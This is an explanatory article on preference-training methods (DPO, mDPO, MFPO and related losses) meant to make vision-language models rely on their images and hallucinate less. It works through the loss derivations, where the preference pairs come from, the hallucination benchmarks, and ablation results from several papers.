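# Training vision-language models to rely on their images with preference pairs that differ only in key regions

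## Vision-language models, hallucination and preference pairs

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image as well as text as input and answers in text. It can describe a photograph, read a street sign or answer a question about a chart. Such models often hallucinate, which means that their answers include content the image does not support. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had human annotators check 146 answers from GPT-4V, then OpenAI's most advanced vision-language model, and found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of them.

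One remedy is preference training, which uses preference pairs to train a model to favour one example (the chosen) over another (the dispreferred). Usually the two examples are rival answers to the same question about the same image. A newer kind of pair keeps the answer fixed and varies the image, training the model to favour the answer more strongly when given the original image than when given a copy that lacks the evidence for it. In *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distort only the part of the image that matters for the answer. (MLLM, or multimodal large language model, here means a vision-language model.) They claim that their method, MFPO, makes models with 7 billion parameters as trustworthy as models with 13 billion, 34 billion and more, as measured by performance on three hallucination benchmarks.

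### How an image reaches the answer

A typical open model has three parts. The vision encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that records what the patch looks like. The projector, usually a small neural network, converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted vectors, called image tokens, and the question as one sequence, and generates an answer. LLaVA-1.5, which Jiang and colleagues use for most of their experiments, joins the vision encoder CLIP to the language model Vicuna. LLaVA-1.5 was trained first on 558,000 images with matching text and then on 665,000 examples of instructions with good answers, according to *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of MFPO.

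The answer comes out one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ its adjustable weights, $x$ the input (image and question), $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. Each token therefore depends on both the input and the preceding tokens, but the formula doesn't specify how much each should count. If the preceding tokens alone make some next token very likely, the model can produce it while making little use of the image.

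*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that captioned a photograph of a meal "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. To find the source of the error, the researchers trained two further models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork", followed by "spoon" and "bowl". The error was therefore a plausible way to finish the sentence, but the photograph did not support it. Across the captioning systems compared, those that hallucinated more also tended to make errors of this kind, in which the wrong word fits the preceding text.

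The small captioning networks of 2018 made this error, and models built on large language models still do. Yu and colleagues noticed that many models report a person whenever an image shows a street. They took the ten objects most common in pictures of living rooms and measured how often models invented them. LLaVA-1.5 did so at a rate of 25.2% over all test images and 41.8% on living rooms, while GPT-4V's rate rose from 8.2% to 19.4%. The effect was weaker in other scenes, and in bathrooms it reversed for two of the five models, though for one of them by only 0.1 points. The models still use the image, since they need it to recognize a living room, but they seem to identify the scene only coarsely and then add objects that usually appear in such scenes.

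### From preference pairs to a loss

Most methods that try to break this habit build on direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived it from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. DPO keeps the mathematics of RLHF but needs no separate reward model.

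Let $y_w$ be the chosen answer to a prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the dispreferred one (the letters stand for winning and losing). A reward function $r(x,y)$ gives each answer a number, higher for better. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two rewards into the probability that a judge picks $y_w$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

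where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters. To train the reward model, one minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the pairs in a data set $\mathcal{D}$.

The second stage adjusts the language model $\pi_\theta$. It needs a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed copy of the model from before preference training, and its goal is

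$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average) of the answers that the model produces. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those answers; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how strongly this difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could start producing kinds of text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

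This problem has an exact solution. A rearrangement turns the objective into a KL divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that $\pi_\theta$ cannot affect. The divergence is smallest when the two coincide, so the best possible model $\pi^*$ is that distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

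The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It sums over every possible answer, which makes it costly even to estimate. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model.

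A toy case shows what $Z$ does. Suppose the broccoli plate had only two possible captions, one with the fork and one without. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 1. Then $Z = 0.6 + 0.4e \approx 1.69$, and the best model gives the captions probabilities of about 0.36 and 0.64. Their implicit rewards are about −0.52 and 0.48, each lower than the true reward by $\log Z \approx 0.52$. The gap between them is still 1, the same as the gap between the true rewards.

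DPO rests on this. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt carry the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction inside $\sigma$ removes it. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is a loss that anyone can compute from the probabilities of two answers under two models:

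$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big)\big],\qquad \hat r(y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\hat r(y)$ is the implicit reward of an answer, with the log-ratio written as a difference of two logarithms. Training pushes the implicit rewards of the two answers apart, and pushes harder when the dispreferred answer has the higher one. Because the loss depends only on the gap between them, it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the probability of the dispreferred answer falls by a larger factor. Wang and colleagues observed that the probability of the chosen answer often does fall during training. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With $\beta =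 0.1$, the value in the mDPO experiments, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the other lowers the loss only to about 0.63, so the model can move well away from its reference before the loss becomes small.

For a vision-language model the prompt consists of an image $m$ and a question $t$. The common practice, Jiang and colleagues note, is to join the two into a single $x$ and apply the loss as it stands. The cancellation then holds because both answers come with the same $m$ and the same $t$; a pair with two different images has two partition functions, and researchers dispute whether one may drop them. (The mDPO paper prints the last term of the reward as plain $Z$ instead of $\beta\log Z$. Where the term cancels, the slip does no harm.)

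### Where the pairs come from

Some preference pairs come from human correction. Yu and colleagues collected answers to about 1,400 prompts from a vision-language model called Muffin and asked annotators to rewrite only the segments that were wrong. Each pair consists of the original answer, labelled as rejected, and the corrected answer, labelled as chosen. For the broccoli plate, the two captions would differ only in the mention of a fork. The answers in the finished set average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41.2% concern objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes such as colour, and 5.3% actions. The rest are miscellaneous.

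They asked for corrections because rankings of long answers are hard to give and hard to learn from. Two long descriptions of a picture usually have different merits and faults, so annotators disagree about which is better, and the preferred one may still be wrong. The descriptions also differ in style and phrasing, and the model may learn these differences even though they are unrelated to accuracy. Training on corrections seems to take less data. With 200 corrections, the model reached a hallucination rate comparable to that from about ten times as many ranked pairs from an earlier project, LLaVA-RLHF. Yu and colleagues also altered DPO to give the corrected segments extra weight, but this appears to matter much less than the data. Plain DPO on the same corrections left hallucinations in 57.5% of the 146 test answers and the weighted version in 55.5%, a difference of three answers. Jiang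 and colleagues take their text pairs from this set of corrections.

The other common source of preference pairs is a stronger model's ratings. In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) gathered about 80,000 instructions with images and collected answers to each from four models chosen at random from a pool of twelve. GPT-4V rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical acceptability. They averaged each answer's three ratings, compared all six pairs of answers per instruction and discarded ties. They trained the model Silkie on the resulting data set, VLFeedback. On 100 randomly drawn comparisons, three human annotators agreed with GPT-4V 83.1% of the time on average.

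That is respectable agreement, but on overall quality rather than accuracy about the picture. Because the ratings are averaged, an answer with 5 for helpfulness and 4 for faithfulness beats one with 3 and 5 if both are equally harmless, and training then favours the less faithful answer. Li and colleagues note that the helpfulness and faithfulness ratings are distributed so similarly that one may influence the other. They also warn that GPT-4V, which was both the judge and the top-rated model in the pool, may favour its own style. Still, the set is large and easy to reuse. The mDPO experiments draw 10,000 pairs from it, and *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025) follows mDPO's choice of sample.

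### What the benchmarks count

The oldest measure in use is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It relies on COCO, a large collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. A program picks out the objects in a caption, maps synonyms to the labels ("player" counts as a person), and checks each one against the objects that the labels or the human-written captions place in the image. Two rates follow:

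$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

In their photograph of a woman on the phone, there is no bench, but one system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a *bench*". One of the three objects in the caption is invented, so its CHAIR$_i$ is 0.33 and its CHAIR$_s$ is 1. A second system left the bench out and scored zero on both. Together, the two captions contain five object mentions, one of them invented, so CHAIR$_i$ is 0.20 and CHAIR$_s$ is 0.50.

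CHAIR is still in use, but its test conditions vary, and scores from different set-ups are not comparable. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses the same limit and specifies 500 random COCO images. Object HalBench, the version used in the MFPO and mDPO papers, has 300 instances and eight wordings of the request for a detailed description.

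CHAIR checks only objects, and only 80 kinds of them. Judging by the corrections in RLHF-V, nearly three fifths of the errors that people mark are of other kinds, such as placing a cup on the wrong side of a plate or describing three dogs instead of two. The gap appears in RLHF-V's results, where training cut the share of answers with hallucinations from 50.5% to 12.2% on Object HalBench but only from 74.7% to 55.5% when people looked for errors of every type.

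MMHal-Bench is broader but smaller. It has 96 questions, one for each combination of eight question types (including attributes, counting, comparison, spatial relations and false premises) and twelve topics. GPT-4 compares each answer with a human answer and a list of objects in the image, then scores it from 0 to 6 and judges whether it hallucinates. The hallucination rate is the share of answers judged to hallucinate. Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on this benchmark because the annotations it works from are incomplete, so they had people judge the answers instead. With only 96 questions, a hallucination rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

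The third benchmark is AMBER, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*. They chose 1,004 images from test sets and copyright-free collections, to avoid pictures that models had met in training, and annotated all visible objects, background included. For each image they also listed objects that are absent but that a model might well imagine. The model receives the request "Describe this image." and a program computes four numbers without the help of another language model. For the bench caption, suppose that the annotators had found four objects in the photograph, the woman and the phone among them, and had put the bench on the list of likely inventions:

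| Measure | Definition for one answer | Bench caption |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | invented objects as a share of objects mentioned | 1/3 |
| Coverage | objects really present that the answer mentions, as a share of all objects present | 2/4 |
| Hallucination rate | 1 if the answer invents any object, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Cognition | mentioned objects on the list of likely inventions, as a share of objects mentioned | 1/3 |

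The benchmark's figures are percentages averaged over all images. The tables in the MFPO and mDPO papers label AMBER's first measure CHAIR$_s$, which can mislead because that name refers to the per-answer rate, while the measure is a share of objects. For LLaVA-1.5 that share is 7.8%, while 36.4% of its answers contain at least one invented object. AMBER also includes yes-or-no questions, which the mDPO experiments do not use.

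Coverage is on the list because a model can lower its hallucination rate by saying less. The caption "a woman" would score zero on every measure of hallucination in the table but would be nearly useless. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore reports recall, which is in effect the same as coverage, alongside CHAIR. Object HalBench has no such check. In the RLHF-V comparison, LRV, whose makers had limited the length of its answers, had one of the lower hallucination rates on Object HalBench (32.3%) but the lowest score of the nine models for informativeness.

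Models that mention more objects have more chances to make a mistake. On AMBER, GPT-4V mentioned 67.1% of the objects present, while Qwen-VL, an open model from Alibaba, mentioned 49.4%. GPT-4V invented a smaller share of the objects it mentioned (4.6% against 5.5%), but more of its answers contained an invented object (30.7% against 23.6%).

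## Why the image can go unused, and the image reward loss

Every pair in ordinary preference training comes with an image, but a model can learn to prefer the chosen answer without using that image. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, show how by splitting the model's preference into two parts. Take an image $m$, a question $t$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$. Then

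$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,t)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,t)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid t)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid t)}}_{\text{text part}}+\underbrace{\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)}_{\text{image part}},\qquad \ell(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,t)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid t)}$$

The text part is the preference the model would have if given only the question. $\ell(y)$ is how much the image raises the log-probability of answer $y$, so the image part is positive when the image raises the log-probability of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one. The DPO loss depends only on the sum of the two parts, since the reference model's probabilities are constants. Training can therefore lower the loss through either part or both.

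For the photograph of the broccoli plate, the chosen caption leaves out the invented fork. A model can learn this preference by checking the photograph for a fork, or by becoming less likely to write "fork" after "broccoli and a". Both solutions can give the same loss on this pair. The text-only solution also helps on a benchmark such as Object HalBench, because a model that seldom mentions forks will rarely invent one. But the model then also leaves out forks that are in the photograph.

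### Three experiments on how much the image matters

Wang and colleagues tested the text-only solution directly. They used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small model that joins the vision encoder SigLIP to the language model Phi-2, on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback. Then they repeated the training with every image removed from the pairs. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

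The result is weaker than it first looks, because ordinary DPO hardly changed the model, and two kinds of training that both have little effect will give similar results. DPO raised the model's score from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6 and lowered its hallucination rate from 58% to 56%, a difference of about two answers out of 96. The experiment also doesn't show whether the loss or the data is responsible. VLFeedback's ratings are based on more than faithfulness, so in many pairs the better answer may be recognizable from the text alone. Wang and colleagues blame the loss, because more pairs did not help DPO while their own method kept improving as the data grew. But their method also changes the data, by adding altered images to the pairs.

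Jiang and colleagues tested a preference-trained LLaVA-1.5 on a sample of 100 images, first intact and then degraded with severe noise. Its performance differed by only 9%. The model kept giving the preferred answers when much of the evidence for them was gone. They also examined its attention, the weight the model gives each image token, and found that it concentrated more on the surroundings of the object in question than on the object itself.

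This is more relevant because it concerns how the trained model behaves when the picture changes. But the 9% describes the model only after preference training, so it does not show whether that training made the model insensitive to the picture or whether it already was. The figure also depends on the questions, since anyone can guess the colour of a banana without a picture. Noise that looks severe to a person may also leave large shapes recognizable to a vision encoder. With 100 images, the figure could easily be off by several percentage points.

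The third experiment used a model that had not yet gone through preference training. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* reports its perplexity on 1,000 captions. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

$$\text{PPL}(y)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid \text{input},y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Lower values mean that the model found the text more predictable. Each caption came from CounterCurate, a collection of paired images, and had one image that matched it (a dog, say) and one that contradicted it (a cat). A model that used its images well would find the caption most predictable with the matching image. The averages ran the other way. Perplexity was lowest with no image at all and highest with the matching image, above even the contradictory one.

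The comparison with no image is hard to interpret because a model trained to converse about pictures may expect a long description whenever a picture is present, so any image could make a terse caption less predictable. Comparing the matching image with the contradictory one avoids this problem, and the caption was still less predictable with the matching image. But perplexity averages over every word of the caption, while the contrast between the images may affect only "dog". The reversal could come from the other words, or from stylistic differences between photographs and the synthetic images in many of these pairs. Measuring the decisive word alone would be more informative. Still, the experiment makes it likely that the neglect of images begins before preference training, which would mean that DPO fails to correct an existing problem.

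Later diagnostics also suggest that models underuse the image, though this evidence has gaps too. Feng and colleagues took 200 samples and compared the model's internal representations of the original images with those of copies that lacked key content. The two sets of representations largely overlapped, both in a base LLaVA model and after DPO. However, the sets can overlap even if every image's representation changes substantially when its key content is removed. *Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's preference for the chosen answer strengthens when a helpful caption accompanies the image. The change was close to zero for DPO and two of its variants, but the caption may have added little new information because the image was always in the input. Models whose preferences strengthened more did also hallucinate less on Object HalBench and AMBER.

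How much a model relies on its image also depends on the layout of the prompt. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) describes tests of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in which the image and the text gave conflicting evidence. Before DPO, the model mostly followed whichever source came last. After DPO on 1,834 preference pairs, it followed the image less when the image came last and the text more when the text came last. Most of these diagnostics are a single test with a single layout, so their results can be misleading about how much a model neglects images.

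### The image reward loss

The remedy that Wang and colleagues proposed is a second loss in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. They call it conditional preference optimization. Jiang and colleagues use the same formula and differ in how they alter the image: mDPO crops it at random, while MFPO adds noise to its key regions. With $m$ for the original image and $m'$ for the altered one, the image reward loss is

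$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,y_w)-\hat r(m',y_w)\big)\big],\qquad \hat r(m,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,t)}$$

The dispreferred answer $y_l$ does not appear. Since only the image varies, as *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) puts it in its account of such losses, the model has to learn the preference from visual information alone. (The formula drops both partition functions, which is the disputed step.)

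The loss compares how much the chosen answer's probability has changed with each image since the start of training. Even if the reference model already makes that answer a thousand times as likely with the original image as with the altered one, both implicit rewards start at zero, so the loss starts at 0.693. Training lowers the loss only by making this ratio larger than it was in the reference model.

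The gradient shows what a training step does. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the two rewards. For one pair,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,t)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m',t)\big]$$

Training moves the weights against this gradient. The first term in the brackets raises the answer's probability with the original image, and the second lowers it with the altered image. Many changes to the weights would make the answer more likely whatever the image shows, for instance by strengthening the tendency of one word to follow another. These changes contribute equally to both terms and cancel, leaving only changes that act through the difference between the images. In a long answer, words unrelated to the altered region contribute little, because their gradients are nearly the same in both terms.

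The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ sets the size of the step. It starts at 0.5, approaches 1 when the model strongly prefers the wrong option, and approaches 0 when the rewards are far apart in the correct order. If the altered image is easy to tell from the original, $\Delta$ grows within a few steps, the factor shrinks, and the text loss determines most of the remaining training. Jiang and colleagues suspect that this is why crude alterations helped less in their experiments.

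An example with $\beta=0.1$ shows how the text loss and the image reward loss differ. Suppose training raises the chosen answer's log-ratio by 5 with either image and lowers the dispreferred answer's by 5. In the text loss, the gap between the rewards is $0.1\times(5+5)=1$, and the loss falls from 0.693 to $-\log\sigma(1)=0.313$. In the image reward loss, the gap is $0.1\times(5-5)=0$, so the loss stays at 0.693. The drop in the text loss therefore did not come from the model telling the two images apart.

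Now suppose the chosen answer's log-ratio is +2 with the original image and −3 with the altered one. The answer has become about seven times more likely when the image shows the evidence and twenty times less likely when it doesn't. The gap is $0.1\times(2+3)=0.5$, so the image reward loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.474$.

### Lowering the loss without better use of the evidence

The loss is also 0.474 if the log-ratio is 0 with the original image and −5 with the altered one. The chosen answer is then only as likely as before with the original image, and less likely with the altered one. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss, even though the chosen answer has become less likely with the original image too.

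A model should assign an answer lower probability when the altered image no longer contains the evidence for it. But a model can do this without locating the evidence. It may learn to detect noise or missing patches and lower the probability of any description of such an image. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* raises this objection to both mDPO and MFPO, since a model can reject unrealistic images without examining the details that the answer mentions. Users mostly supply undamaged photographs, where detecting damage is of little use.

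That paper's alternative adds a baseline, the reward for the same answer with no image. One term of its loss falls as the reward with the matching image rises relative to the baseline, and the other falls as the reward with the contradictory image drops relative to it. Making the answer less likely with the contradictory image now lowers only the second term. This is only a partial fix, because training also changes the baseline. If the answer becomes much less likely with no image, and even less likely with the contradictory image, both terms fall even though its probability with the matching image doesn't change.

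Ko and colleagues had the same problem with their captions. Their loss trains the model to prefer the chosen answer more strongly with the caption than without it, but the model can lower this loss just by weakening its preference when the caption is missing. They therefore also apply the ordinary DPO loss to the input without the caption, which keeps the model preferring the chosen answer there.

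*PEA-DPO* shows how far a loss of this type can depend on lowering a probability. Feng and colleagues drop the reference model, use the answer's average log-probability per token, and stop training the model to widen the gap between the original and altered images once it reaches 4.5. Because a log-probability cannot exceed zero, reaching that gap requires an average of −4.5 or lower with the altered image, a typical token probability of about 1%, however likely the answer becomes with the original image. This target is severe, since the altered images lack only 9% of their area. The trained model still hallucinated far less than its base, so lowering the probability can go together with good results, although the share of real objects that the 7B model mentioned on AMBER fell from 51.0% to 46.7%.

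### The margin loss and the falling probability of chosen answers

The image reward loss, like the text loss, depends only on a gap, so it does not prevent the fall in the chosen answer's probability that occurs under DPO. Against this fall Wang and colleagues added a third loss, which they call an anchor and Jiang and colleagues call a margin loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,y_w)-\delta\big)$$

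It involves one answer and one image, and falls as the chosen answer's reward rises above the threshold $\delta$. Both methods set $\delta=0$, which is the reward at the start of training. Both add the three losses with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}$$

The margin loss separates cases that the image reward loss treats as equal. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, the examples above come out as follows:

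| Log-ratio with original image | Log-ratio with altered image | Image reward loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +5 | 0.693 | 0.474 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.474 | 0.598 |
| 0 | −5 | 0.474 | 0.693 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.474 | 0.744 |

The anchor encourages a positive reward but does not guarantee one, although Wang and colleagues write that it forces the reward to be positive. Its gradient includes the factor $\sigma(\delta-\hat r)$, which is 0.5 when the reward equals the threshold. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is still 0.38 after the answer has become 148 times more likely, and only 0.62 if the answer becomes 148 times less likely. Over this range, the loss pushes fairly steadily towards the chosen answers, much like ordinary training on good examples.

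At first sight it is odd that the chosen answer should need such a push, because the text loss already contains a term that raises its probability. The explanation lies in the shared weights. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A small gradient step on the text loss changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

This is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions and $g_l$ is sufficiently longer. Similar answers tend to have similar gradients, and a token's gradient tends to grow as the token becomes less likely, so the risk increases as training makes the dispreferred answer less likely. Words that the two answers share cancel exactly before the first difference but not after it, because the later words follow different text. The same formula applies to the image reward loss if $g_l$ stands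 for the gradient of the chosen answer with the altered image. The two answers are then identical and the images may differ in a single region, so lowering the answer's probability with the altered image can easily lower it with the original image too.

The decline also occurs outside vision-language models. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) reports a text-only case in which DPO lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and the dispreferred outputs until the generated text degenerated. Adding a term that favours raising the preferred output's probability above its initial value made training much more stable. *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies mDPO's three losses to models that answer questions about sound, again with a threshold of zero. Jiang and colleagues plotted the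 rewards over three epochs (passes through the data) and found that the rewards of chosen and rejected answers fell together without the margin loss, while those of the chosen answers held steady when it was included.

The most detailed study of the decline in vision-language models is *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 320,000 preference pairs and tracked the implicit rewards. Under DPO, the reward for chosen answers rose early, then declined and ended near +2, while the reward for dispreferred answers fell to about −25. They argue that the lost probability moves from words grounded in the image to words that are merely common, and that this shift causes hallucination.

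Their remedy weakens the push against the dispreferred answer once the gap is wide enough. In place of the difference $\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)$, their loss uses

$$\hat r(y_w)-\alpha\,\hat r(y_l),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\hat r(y_w)-\tau}{\hat r(y_l)},\qquad \tau=0.1\,(|y_w|+|y_l|)$$

The target gap $\tau$ grows with the length of the answers and is 20 for two answers of 100 tokens each. Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant and, in the experiments, keeps it between 0.3 and 0.95. If the two answers' rewards are 2 and −10, the gap of 12 is below the target. The formula then gives $\alpha=1.8$, which is capped at 0.95, so the loss is close to ordinary DPO. If the rewards are 10 and −20, the gap of 30 exceeds the target, and $\alpha=0.5$ halves the push against the dispreferred answer. With this loss, the reward settled near +10 for preferred answers and near −20 for dispreferred ones, a slightly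 wider final gap than under DPO.

On POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models recognize which objects are in a picture, the 14B model scored 88.48 before preference training, 86.89 after DPO and 89.22 after ACPO. The 8B model scored 88.80 before preference training, 86.85 after DPO and 89.32 after ACPO. Most of ACPO's advantage over DPO on this benchmark therefore comes from avoiding the drop in score that DPO caused.

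It is less certain that the falling reward caused that damage. A reward of +2 is above zero, so DPO still left the chosen answers more likely than under the reference model, though it had lost part of an earlier gain. DPO-Shift, a variant with a fixed offset, kept roughly half of ACPO's gain in chosen reward, yet the 14B model scored 89.00 with it, almost as high as with ACPO. The 8B model scored only 86.87 with DPO-Shift, which is more consistent with the falling reward being the cause. Huang and colleagues used a private data set and did not include mDPO's anchor among their baselines, so their results don't show whether their more elaborate loss improves on that simpler one.

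Wang and colleagues also tried anchors that push other rewards below zero. Adding one for the dispreferred answer changed little. The share of answers with an invented object on Object HalBench rose from 27.0% to 29.3%, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 42% to 39%. Adding another for the chosen answer with the altered image raised the Object HalBench figure to 34.7%. This second anchor directly encourages the shortcut of making the chosen answer less likely with the altered image, and the result suggests that encouraging the shortcut more does not help.

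### What each loss contributes

Both teams trained models without some of the losses. The table shows the percentage of Object HalBench answers with an invented object, followed by the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate in brackets. Lower is better for both.

| Losses in training | mDPO, Bunny-3B | MFPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.0 (58) | 53.6 (59) |
| Text | 44.3 (56) | not reported |
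| Text and margin | 40.3 (53) | 21.9 (53) |
| Image and margin | not reported | 24.4 (56) |
| Text and image | 34.3 (48) | 16.9 (50) |
| Text, image and margin | 27.0 (42) | 13.4 (49) |

For Bunny, the image reward loss is clearly the most important part. Without it, the Object HalBench figure is 40.3%, only slightly better than the base model's 43.0%. Adding it lowers the figure by 13.3 points. Because the benchmark has 300 instances, the standard error of a difference between two such percentages is three to four points, and 13.3 is well above that. The margin loss lowers the figure by 7.3 points when the image reward loss is present and by 4.0 when it is absent. We would expect this pattern if the image reward loss added to the downward drag on chosen answers, but the difference between 7.3 and 4.0 is too small to establish that it does.

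MFPO's results look quite different. Text pairs and the margin loss alone reduce the share of faulty answers from 53.6% to 21.9%, nearly four fifths of the full method's 40.2-point reduction. The image reward loss removes another 8.5 points, more than a third of the remaining faulty answers, but most of MFPO's improvement on this benchmark does not depend on altered images. The text pairs are the human corrections from RLHF-V, which had already brought a similarly large drop in another model without altered images.

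The run without the text loss is more puzzling, because it reached 24.4% without ever showing the model a dispreferred answer. The image reward loss may work well on its own, or the margin loss may account for much of the result, since it trains the model directly on the corrected answers. Both of MFPO's runs with a single preference loss include the margin loss. Jiang and colleagues report no run with the margin loss alone, which would show how much simple imitation of good answers achieves. Removing the margin loss from the full method worsens the result by 3.5 points, about one standard error.

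*PEA-DPO* also found that each of the two preference losses helps by itself and that using both works best, in tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B without a margin loss. Training with only one of them cut the share of invented objects on AMBER from 7.8% to 4.2% or 2.5%, depending on the loss, and training with both cut it to 1.9%.

None of these loss comparisons includes coverage, so a loss could seem useful because it makes the model say less. This is a serious possibility for Bunny, whose coverage on AMBER fell from 75.6% to 67.4% with the full mDPO method but only to 74.1% with plain DPO. LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage rose from 51.0% to 55.7% with MFPO, so shorter or vaguer answers cannot explain its gains.

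Better evidence that the models use their images comes from the MMHal-Bench questions with a false premise, such as those about an object that is not in the picture. A model that relies on the text will accept the premise. On these questions Bunny scored 0.83 out of 6 before preference training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 1.08 to 3.67 with MFPO. But there are only twelve such questions, and a model could also score higher by doubting every premise. Bunny's score on questions about attributes such as colour also fell from 3.92 to 3.08, so its perception did not improve in every respect.

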